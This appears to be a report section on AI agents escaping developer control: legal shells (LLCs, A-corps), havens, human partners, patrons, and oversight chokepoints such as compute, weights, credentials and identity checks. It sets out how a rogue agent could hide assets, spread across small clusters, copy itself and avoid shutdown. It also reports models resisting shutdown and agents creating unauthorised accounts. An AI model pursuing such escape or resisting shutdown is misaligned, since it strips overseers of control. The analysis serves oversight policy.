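A cryptocurrency wallet can replace a bank account for an agent that buys only digital services. Qu and colleagues point out that OpenRouter and others already accept cryptocurrency for the use of language models. But a wallet won't help an agent lease a building or sue a supplier that cheats it. The agent needs a legal person to do those things, meaning a human being or an organisation that can own property and make contracts, and software is neither. *Algorithmic Entities*, by the law professor LoPucki (2018), argues that an agent without a company would be stuck in the criminal underworld, where it could collect ransoms but would have few ways to use the money. It could pose as a human being, but that is fraud, and someone might expose it.

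Another law professor, Shawn Bayern, had proposed a way round this in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017). He accepts that software is not a legal person but argues that it can exercise many of a person's rights through a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American type of company. A founder sets up two LLCs, each with an operating agreement under which a program makes the company's decisions. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and resigns from both. No human member remains, but each company still has a member, as the law requires.

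LoPucki's main worry is how easily a company controlled by software could choose its own law. A company can register almost anywhere, regardless of where it does business, and the place of registration determines who may control it and what it must disclose. If one government banned companies controlled by software, such a company could merge into a new one elsewhere without moving any of its property. In 1999 the European Union's top court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners had avoided stricter Danish rules by forming it in Britain. Governments that sell registrations have little reason to be strict because they earn money from them. In the mid-2000s, registrations brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue.

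The company could also copy itself as insurance. LoPucki notes that if a company has a copy in each of ten jurisdictions, and each has a 90% chance of banning it, the company can expect one copy to survive. One is the average number of survivors. The chance that at least one copy survives is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if the jurisdictions decide independently, and lower if they follow one another's lead.

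LoPucki tested whether Delaware requires human directors by registering a corporation there that had no board and left its management to an LLC. The state granted the charter, though this doesn't show that a court would uphold a program's decisions if they were challenged. The eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki examined were stricter. All of them required a company to have members or shareholders from the start, although these could be other companies. Only the Cayman Islands and Ras al-Khaimah, one of the United Arab Emirates, required no human officer. In Germany, Japan and India, a program could apparently hire someone for the post and dismiss anyone who disobeyed. Swiss law gives the human managers duties of their own, and Bayern, Burri and colleagues conclude in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that a Swiss stock corporation can't give software the position of a legal person without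 human involvement.

Bayern sees little extra danger in such companies, because software can already do almost anything through one willing person. LoPucki answers that relying on that person is a weakness, because a human controller can go to prison, may balk at violence and is hard to replace, whereas a program can run any number of companies at once. Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that ordinary corporations already behave much as LoPucki fears, and that governments may be unwilling to punish the people in charge. If so, removing the human controller removes a threat of punishment that states seldom carry out, although the Moldovan bank fraud did lead to prison sentences for two of the country's most powerful men.

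Lawyers also disagree about whether Bayern's method works. Matthew Scherer reads the American statutes as allowing an LLC without members only for brief periods. LoPucki shares that doubt but thinks two LLCs that own each other would satisfy the law. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern defends the method against the prediction that judges would find some way to stop it.

### What a court could seize

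A government can seize a company's property within its borders, wherever the company is registered. LoPucki thinks governments don't use this power enough to stop the companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes making it the basis for controlling AI agents.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every act would carry a digital certificate, and anything an agent did with it would bind the company, so a victim wouldn't have to work out which of a thousand copies of an agent was to blame. Arbel and colleagues see instrumental convergence as an opportunity for the law. If agents need money and compute for almost any goal, a court can hinder almost any agent by confiscating those resources. Even an agent that cares nothing about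 the law or the victim would then have a reason to avoid paying damages.

An agent could copy its weights to a machine outside the A-corp, but the copy would have none of the A-corp's property. Arbel and colleagues call such a copy "effectively unbanked". They expect sellers of compute to prefer customers they can sue.

Suppose an A-corp owns $2 million and could gain $500,000 by fraud. If there is a 40% chance that a court will discover the fraud and take everything the A-corp owned beforehand, the expected loss is $800,000, so the fraud doesn't pay. But if the A-corp first moves $1.5 million to a country that ignores the court, its expected loss falls to $200,000, and the fraud pays. The threat of seizure gives the A-corp a reason to want a haven that it wouldn't have if it owned nothing.

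Seizure may also fail to deter an agent that behaves well only until it is strong enough to go rogue. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent with a profitable A-corp has more to lose by going rogue, but this may not deter the agent if its wealth also improves its chances of success. An A-corp with $10 million and a 5% chance of seizing $100 million would risk an expected loss of $9.5 million for an expected gain of $5 million. If its wealth raised the chance to 20%, the expected loss would be $8 million and the expected gain $20 million.

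The A-corp's human owner could also pay out all its money as a dividend and close it, leaving the agent that earned the money with nothing. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might instead reward an agent that manages the company well by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. The agent would then depend on the owner's good faith, much as a minority shareholder depends on a controller's, and would benefit from courts that enforce promises. But under this proposal it couldn't sue the owner, because its only legal identity would be the company, which belongs to the owner.

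The A-corp doesn't exist yet. The closest American laws, in Wyoming and Tennessee, recognise organisations governed by a computer program that records their members' consensus. An ordinary LLC can also follow an agent's decisions for as long as its members allow. Delaware and Wyoming register LLCs without asking for the owners' names, and since the Treasury's 2025 exemption, the federal government doesn't ask for them either. An agent can therefore use a company quite easily today, but the company owns the property, and any human members can take back control.

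### Partners who can go to prison

An agent that relies on a human partner has the weakness LoPucki describes. An unwitting courier needs no protection, but a director who knowingly signs false filings for the agent does, as does a sponsor who knowingly pays for the servers it uses to commit fraud. These people have homes, savings and families to lose, and they may refuse to help unless someone protects them from the police.

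Suppose a director wants $30,000 a year for each percentage point of risk of going to prison. If the risk is 10%, the AI agent has to pay the director $300,000 a year. If a minister can discourage the police enough to reduce the risk to 2%, the agent has to pay only $60,000. The minister's help is then worth up to $240,000 a year to the agent, even though the agent itself can't be imprisoned.

Partners can also change sides, as Shor did against Filat. A director facing trial could offer prosecutors an agent's passwords and the locations of its copies. The agent could tell each partner as little as possible, but then its partners could do less for it.

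Some people may launch an agent and give up control of it to avoid blame. LoPucki expects this to work in some cases, because prosecutors may be unable to prove intent. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis argues that courts should treat the actions of a company's algorithms as the company's own, much as they do with employees' actions. Victims could then sue a company with money and managers, if such a company is still behind the agent.

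An agent might also protect its human partner. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, imagines an agent that does what its owner really wants. When a court orders her to make it stop, she tells it to, but it carries on because it infers that she doesn't mean it. She then tells the judge that she has done all she can. O'Keefe compares the agent to the trustee of an asset-protection trust, who must ignore instructions that a court has forced the owner to give.

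American judges have grown suspicious of this excuse from people with offshore trusts, and O'Keefe thinks they could also reject it from the owners of disobedient agents. If an owner knew she would go to jail unless her agent stopped, she would sincerely want it to stop, and an agent that followed her real wishes would stop. Jailing an owner would be harder to justify if her agent had obeyed every instruction for years and its refusal surprised her as much as the judge. O'Keefe doubts that courts would change their rules until they had seen several such cases.

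A court can stop the agent more easily than the trustee, though. The Cook Islands' courts protect a trustee there from foreign judgments, but if the agent runs on a local server, the judge can order the hosting company to switch it off. To get the same protection, the owner would have to run the agent in a country that ignores such orders, so she would need a haven for the machine even if she no longer needed one for her money.

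### Defenders a model didn't ask for

An agent that can't hide from the people who control its machines needs them to leave it running. A model can gain defenders without seeking them, as happened with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that users found warm, though critics thought it too agreeable.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model, and users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI restored access after some paying customers said that they needed more time to adapt their work and preferred the older model's manner, according to OpenAI (2026). On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users planned demonstrations outside its headquarters, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, and the #keep4o movement wrote of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), but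 OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. OpenAI's own figures, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), show that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still used GPT-4o every day.

Many of these people were grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models and Its Impact* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and an English-speaking one who felt they had lost a companion. But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of personal attachment in only 27% of 1,482 posts. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o or resented losing the right to choose. In a larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), about a fifth of some 57,400 posts were about the campaign itself or about users' rights and AI governance.

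Users organised against GPT-4o's retirement on their own, and the model only had to be pleasant to talk to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. An agent that deliberately sought defenders could presumably win more support.

The campaign won GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that OpenAI also kept it available to software developers, but doesn't credit the campaign for that. A control-seeking agent would gain less from such support than a fugitive gains from a patron. The campaigners wanted to keep using GPT-4o on OpenAI's machines and under OpenAI's control. They didn't ask OpenAI to give it money or passwords.

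Developers and governments can do far more to protect a system. A developer that earns most of its income from one model can fight a shutdown order in court and limit what investigators see. A government that relies on a system for intelligence or defence can keep its logs secret and refuse foreign requests to switch it off, much as Russia refused to notify Shor of an indictment. The system would then have a powerful patron, but that patron might switch to a better system. It could also retrain the system it has been protecting to have different goals, which the Kremlin can't do to Shor.

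If American courts accepted companies controlled by software, an agent could pay for political support. LoPucki notes that US companies have a right to spend money on election campaigns, and that an agent could exercise this right through a company it controlled.

A developer can also make shutdown less final. In November 2025 Anthropic published commitments to preserve retired models. Arbel and colleagues argue that such a promise gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown only if what the developer preserves shares the agent's goals. An agent that got its goals from its instructions and memory might gain nothing if the developer kept only the model's weights.

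### What changes as an agent grows

A small agent can probably do without havens, courts or political protection. An insider steals to live well later, so she needs to keep the money safe for decades and stay free to spend it. An agent uses up most of what it takes, and a court can't order it to return rented compute it has already used. An agent that rents one server for $17,000 a month and keeps three months' costs in reserve owns about $51,000, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. PrivatBank waited more than seven years for its judgment, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were finished in less than a week. If a court took years to rule against those agents, it would have nobody to jail and no assets to confiscate.

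An agent may not care whether it survives, as long as a copy can finish the work. Arbel and colleagues point out that this depends on the goal, since an agent whose goal is to do something itself gains nothing when a copy does it. They cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a safety group, in which models that are now old sometimes resisted shutdown. The models resisted more when the researchers told them that no other copy existed, which suggests that some of them treated a copy as a partial substitute for their own survival.

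The larger an agent grows, the more likely it is to need these protections. A three-month reserve for a thousand H100 chips is about $6.3 million, more than 120 times what the small agent holds. At last March's price, a one-year contract for that many chips would cost about $20.6 million, and few suppliers would sign one with a customer they couldn't sue. The agent would need a company to sign the contract, and probably directors and a bank. If it bought the chips instead, it would have to keep them in a building that local officials could close. A plan that takes years also gives victims time to win a judgment and find the assets.

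The Hugging Face attack fits the first of these scenarios. The second is based on reasoning, because nobody has yet documented a control-seeking agent with holdings large enough to test it. An agent could also avoid becoming so exposed. If it stays inside a developer, the developer owns the machines and signs the contracts, and the agent only has to escape notice or be too useful to stop. Outside a developer, a thousand small agents with $51,000 each would hold $51 million, and a court might have to pursue them one at a time. But they would lose the lower chip prices that a single large customer can get, and would have to keep a thousand sets of accounts open.

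A very large agent might need no protection, because courts can restrain it only if officials are willing and able to enforce their rulings. Arbel and colleagues consider a future in which companies run by AI control much of the economy, and argue that people could still tax these companies and vote to restrict them. That assumes governments wouldn't already depend on the companies. An agent that rich might prefer weak property rights, as the wealthiest people do in Sonin's model, and could sell protection instead of buying it, as Berezovsky did.

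## Chokepoints for oversight

OpenAI alone could have stopped every agent that attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has that power over an agent that has spread to other people's machines, but such an agent still depends on suppliers, and one of them may be able to stop it.

A chokepoint is a supplier or checkpoint that a taker must pass, that has few substitutes, and that someone accountable can close. Whoever controls it must also see the misuse and act before the taker has finished. Many candidates fail one of these conditions. An insider must buy her shell company, but thousands of firms sell them. An electricity company powers every chip in a building but doesn't see what the chips compute. Nobody can close the bitcoin network. A Cook Islands court could open a trust to the owner's creditors, but it applies laws that the islands wrote to attract such trusts.

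### What closing one supplier achieves

Suppose an agent that has left its developer needs five things: model weights, compute, an account with a supplier, money and a human helper. If it has an independent 80% chance of getting each, it has a 33% chance of getting all five (0.8⁵). If the supplier then starts checking new customers carefully, and the agent's chance of opening an account falls to 10%, its chance of getting all five falls to 4% (0.8⁴ × 0.1), even though the other four are as easy to get as before.

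The gain shrinks if the agent can try other suppliers. With five suppliers and an independent 10% chance at each, it has a 41% chance of opening at least one account, which raises its overall chance to 17%. If it can also try again under new names, 16 attempts restore the original 33%.

In practice the attempts are rarely independent. If all five suppliers use the same verification company, and it always gives the same answer, the agent's chance of success stays at 4%, the same as with one supplier. Suppose instead that the first supplier to refuse the agent adds it to a shared list, which has a 50% chance of making the other four refuse it too. The agent's overall chance of success is then about 10%.

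An agent benefits when meeting one need also meets others. One administrator's credential might give it compute, an account and a budget together. It would then need three separate successes instead of five, and its chance of meeting all five needs would rise from 33% to 51%. Overseers should therefore want each resource to require a separate credential, and suppliers to share what they know about bad customers.

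Qu and colleagues argue that central control affects how common self-supporting agents are, but not whether they exist. An agent can spread across suppliers and countries, and having its own wallet means it doesn't depend on any one sponsor. Invented figures illustrate the argument. If people release 100 such agents a year and each has a 4% chance of getting through, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will, but only about four would be expected to, instead of 33. If each lasted three months, an average of about one would be running at any given time, instead of eight.

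That is a large difference, though Qu and colleagues warn that a few agents could still do great harm, as some early malware did. Their own condition for persistence suggests that control can do more than they acknowledge, since slowing copying can be enough to wipe out a population. The agent would then return only if someone released it again.

However, tighter control also gives people who run agents a reason to build ones that don't depend on any single platform. Qu and colleagues note that suspended accounts and policy changes already threaten these operators' income. Operators can therefore earn more from an agent that isn't tied to one platform.

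### Following the money behind spam

The best evidence on chokepoints comes from the spam trade, which by 2011 had survived years of attempts to block it. That year, *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced everything spammers needed to turn an unwanted email into a sale.

The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Some came from seven outside collections, and others from captured copies of the programs that send spam from hijacked computers. The researchers' software visited the sites, grouped similar pages and picked out shops that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated programs. Most of these shops belonged to a few dozen affiliate programs, which paid spammers a commission and handled payment and delivery. One purchase could therefore reveal which bank served many shops.

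The researchers made more than 100 purchases and identified the receiving bank for 76 of them. One order for pills involved a web address registered in Russia, a website in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in Chennai. The 76 purchases went through only 13 banks, three of which handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis.

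The 95% is a share of spam, not of sales, so a shop that sent many emails and sold almost nothing counts heavily. The figure also depends on the assumption that all the shops in a program used the same bank, which the purchases supported with only two exceptions.

Other suppliers were much easier to replace than banks, even when one had a large share of the business. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but about 900 other companies could register them. Many addresses cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a spammer could rent a server for as little as $30 a month. Few banks would knowingly take such customers, and Levchenko and colleagues could find no middleman willing to open an account in under five days. They kept buying for four months after the study, and in that time many programs changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

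So counting the suppliers that takers use now isn't enough. NauNet served more of the trade than most banks did, but spammers could have left it within minutes.

### What happened when the payments stopped

Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. That doubt was soon tested when companies whose products the shops were copying began to make test purchases and complain to the card networks. The network identified the bank, which had to act or face fines.

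McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 affiliate programs for two years and placed 429 successful orders. They compared the programs' behavior after losing 48 merchant accounts that had drawn complaints with the programs' behavior after abandoning 185 others. Accounts nearly always disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

After a complaint, the program moved to a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% for the other accounts. The researchers could make no further purchase in 21% of cases, nearly the same as the 18% for the other accounts. Most sellers therefore changed banks after a complaint, which was expensive. Banks commonly held back a tenth of such a customer's income for three to six months, and a program that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

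Sellers of pirated software fared worse. No further purchase succeeded after 38% of complaints, though that is only six of 16 accounts. One software maker had pursued every program and then every new account it opened, so any bank that accepted these sellers could expect trouble within weeks. In late November 2011 the program OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum predicted the end of the trade, and a week later wrote that all the software programs had closed.

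The medicine sellers, who were richer and whose opponents were less thorough, adapted. Some telephoned customers or demanded identity documents to screen out investigators. This also put off real customers, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others falsified the code that every card payment carries for the type of goods, and the share of medicine sales with a false code rose from about 10% to nearly 70%. According to a talk by McCoy (2016), the companies that processed these payments were by then sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

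Two programs that sold unauthorized copies of software kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that complained, since only a brand's owner could object to copies of its products. Some programs tried PayPal or bitcoin instead of cards, with little success.

Bitcoin failed because the customers didn't want to use it. An agent that sells to ordinary people, or defrauds them, faces the same problem, and card networks could hurt it in the same way. But this applies only to an agent's income. An agent that pays its suppliers in cryptocurrency only needs suppliers that accept it, and one that steals its compute doesn't have to pay for it.

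### Where an agent could be cut off

The table applies the test to six things an agent may need and, for comparison, to three institutions that can stop a human insider. The speeds are rough and count from when someone notices the misuse.

| Checkpoint | Substitutes | What its operator can see | Who can close it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | None as good for the best closed models; many copies of open ones | Large outgoing files | The developer, in minutes; nobody, once the weights are public |
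| Large compute | Few | Payments, power use, workload | The datacenter's owner, in minutes |
| Cloud accounts | Many suppliers, and other people's accounts | Payments, usage, perhaps a passport | The supplier, in minutes |
| Credentials | As many as the agent can steal | Logins and commands | Whoever issued them, in seconds |
| Payments | Several | Transfers, and sometimes names | A bank or stablecoin issuer, in hours; nobody, for bitcoin |
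| Human helpers | Very many | Usually one small task | A hiring platform, in hours; the police, in weeks |
| Banks (insider) | Many, though fewer are willing | The customer and the transfers | The bank or a court, in days |
| Company registers (insider) | Many countries | Names on a form | The registrar, in months |
| Courts (insider) | Other countries' courts | Whatever the parties prove | A judge, in days for a freeze and years for a judgment |

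Closed weights are an excellent chokepoint until somebody copies them. A cap on outgoing data slows theft even if nobody detects it. If a server can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, an agent needs 100 days to move a 1,000-gigabyte file. Once the weights have been stolen, the developer can do very little, because deleting one copy leaves any others intact, whereas a bank that returns stolen money takes it away from the thief.

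Large-scale compute is the chokepoint most like the banks that spammers relied on. Few companies own thousands of suitable chips, and a newcomer would need years and a great deal of money to acquire them. These companies also know much more about their customers' activity than a bank does, because they can measure what every machine is doing.

Rules for large customers would miss an agent that spreads its computing across many small clusters. An agent with eight chips at each of 125 suppliers controls a thousand chips, and no supplier sees more than eight. It couldn't easily train a large model on machines so far apart, because they would have to exchange huge amounts of data, but it could run a separate copy of itself on each cluster. The rules therefore limit how powerful a hidden agent can become more than they limit the number of hidden agents.

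A cloud supplier's customer list is much more useful for oversight than a company register, because the supplier can watch what its customers do and turn off their machines. A registrar has only what somebody wrote on a form and never sees the company's money. But the supplier has difficulty telling rogue agents from honest customers. Suppose 100 of its million customers are rogue agents. A test that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,100 customers, of whom fewer than one in a hundred will be agents. The supplier can't cut off everyone flagged automatically, so it has to investigate them while the agents keep running.

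It would also have to keep improving the test. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, and used them to help Twitter recognise and suspend millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later the share had fallen to 50%.

An employer can revoke a credential faster than shareholders can remove a director, but it first has to notice the theft. Keys that expire automatically avoid this problem. If a key lasts an hour and an agent has a 98% chance of stealing each replacement, the agent has only about a 3% chance of keeping its access for a week (0.98¹⁶⁸). Expiry doesn't help if the agent has the signing key, as the agents inside OpenAI did.

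Banks are a weaker check on agents than on insiders, because an agent may spend its money within weeks, before anyone can freeze it. An insider who keeps her money for years gives banks and courts more time to find it.

Platforms that recruit helpers are more promising chokepoints than the individual helpers, who are easy to replace and see too little to be suspicious. Qu and colleagues point to RentAHuman, which lets agents hire people for physical tasks. The operator of such a platform can see that the customer who hired one person to collect a parcel also hired a second to forward it and a third to rent an office. An insider's lawyer sees more than any of these helpers but may also owe the insider confidentiality.

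### Who holds the switch

Courts are slow partly because they hear both sides. A cloud supplier that closes an account in minutes, without a hearing, will sometimes ruin an honest business by mistake. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a study of campaigns against counterfeit goods, raises a similar worry about payment companies. Visa, MasterCard and PayPal are so hard to replace that they can cut off a website's income, and they may do this to lawful sites, by accident or on purpose. Chokepoints are effective because there are few alternatives, which also makes mistakes there more harmful. A supplier could limit the damage by suspending an account and keeping its data while a person reviews the case.

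Closing an account also warns the taker. Judges often grant freezing orders without telling the defendant first, since he would otherwise move the money. Investigators who have found six of an agent's ten copies must similarly choose between shutting those down now, which could warn the agent, and waiting until they find the rest, but they have less time. In the earlier example, with three starts and two removals per copy per day, if they shut down the six at once, the other four will on average grow back to ten within a day. If they wait two days to find the rest, the ten will have become about 74. Keeping the investigation secret is therefore worth the delay if the agent isn't spreading, but seldom if it is.

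The developer often controls both of the best switches, the one for closed weights and the one for large compute. It may have good reasons not to use them. Shutting down a model costs it revenue and helps its rivals, and it may also have to explain the shutdown to customers, regulators and people who could sue. Some banks deal with a similar conflict by giving their compliance officer a veto.

The campaign against spam worked because it didn't rely on the banks' goodwill. An outsider could identify a seller's bank by making an ordinary purchase of a few dozen dollars. A software maker that was losing money then complained, the card network could fine the bank, and the bank closed the seller's account.

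Outsiders cannot detect an unauthorised agent in an AI developer's datacenter by making a test purchase. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it, but an agent that quietly used its developer's spare chips would have no outside victim to notice it, and only the developer would have the logs. Outsiders therefore need someone with access to the developer's systems, such as an auditor, to find such an agent.

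American developers have agreed to outside audits. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.

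To find hidden agents, an auditor would need to check whether the company can account for every running process and every administrator account. Such a check should find accounts like the 22 that models had created at OpenAI, but an auditor can only report them. Unless somebody can penalise a company for ignoring the report, the company still decides alone whether to act. Congress may impose firmer duties. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for containment language in the act, a major AI bill.

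### Rules for chips and cloud customers

American rules on who may use advanced chips are aimed mainly at China. For years they restricted the sale of chips but did not clearly cover renting them through the cloud, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the government's power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through Congress in late July. IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

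The Commerce Department then issued a rule without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using datacenters in third countries to get round limits on shipping chips. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required a licence for advanced chips going into a datacenter that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, or in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because buyers there might pass them on.

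The rule is based on where a customer comes from and does not require anyone to check whether there is a person behind it. It may still help against large agents, since a datacenter that has to identify a customer's ultimate parent will ask questions that an agent would struggle to answer. It would do little to stop an agent that rents eight chips through an American shell company.

A rule proposed in January 2024 comes closer to an identity check for agents. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The requirement would cover even free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), so an agent could not avoid the check by using one free trial after another. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted.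 Even if enacted, it would leave a large gap, because an agent with a stolen American identity would not count as foreign.

Suppliers may also report misuse on their own initiative. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A supplier that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, so the most careless suppliers are the least likely to report.

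Another proposal is location verification for chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require it for exported advanced chips. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem further away, but not closer.

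Checking chips' locations would help to find those smuggled into a country that ignores foreign courts, where an agent's owner might want to put them. But the check doesn't show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a rogue agent on a rented server in Virginia.

### Identifying the agents themselves

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs "thin identity", a way to link everything an AI agent does to some human being, much as banks check their customers' identities. In a case they invented, a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. Three months later, federal agents come to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's. AI agents built on several companies' models had worked on the job. Some of them no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection to the contractor's network.

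Dean Ball of Hyperdimensional wants a similar link for agents that work for people, and a permanent number, like an American's Social Security number, for those that don't. A business could then refuse to serve an agent with a criminal record, and the authorities could freeze its assets. The number might belong to a single agent or to a whole family of models. If it belonged to a family, enough crimes by copies of one model could lead to a blacklist of all its self-supporting copies. That would penalize law-abiding copies too, but it would be harder to evade, because an agent can start a new copy of itself much more easily than it can change the model it runs on.

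Such numbers would create a chokepoint only if most sellers refused to deal with agents without one. Ball thinks America is nowhere near having the necessary systems and doubts that the federal government could build them, partly because Americans distrust federal identity schemes. Like any other credential, an identifier could also be stolen by an agent, or used without the knowledge of an owner who had stopped paying attention.

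Ball objects to banning self-supporting agents altogether, because a full ban would shut them out of lawful work and push them into crime. Ball compares such a ban to the war on drugs. If supporting itself by writing blog posts is as illegal as supporting itself by fraud, an agent risks little more by choosing fraud. This is a good argument about agents that people release on purpose and that could earn an honest living, but it has less force for an agent that escaped from its developer. The developer will want to shut it down however it earns its money, so a promise of lawful work gives it little reason to come forward.

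Identity rules would also reduce people's privacy. An agent can claim to be human, so a seller that wants to recognise agents has to check its human customers too. Ball would protect anonymous speech, and suggests that a website could confirm that a user is human without learning who they are. He would not allow anonymous accounts with large amounts of compute. Identity checks limited to those accounts would exempt nearly everyone, because few people rent hundreds of chips, but they would also miss the small clusters.

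Wider checks would catch more of those clusters, but they would also reduce privacy and create a security risk. Each supplier that photographs its customers' passports has to store the photographs, and an agent that broke into one supplier's files could use the stolen photographs to open accounts at the others.
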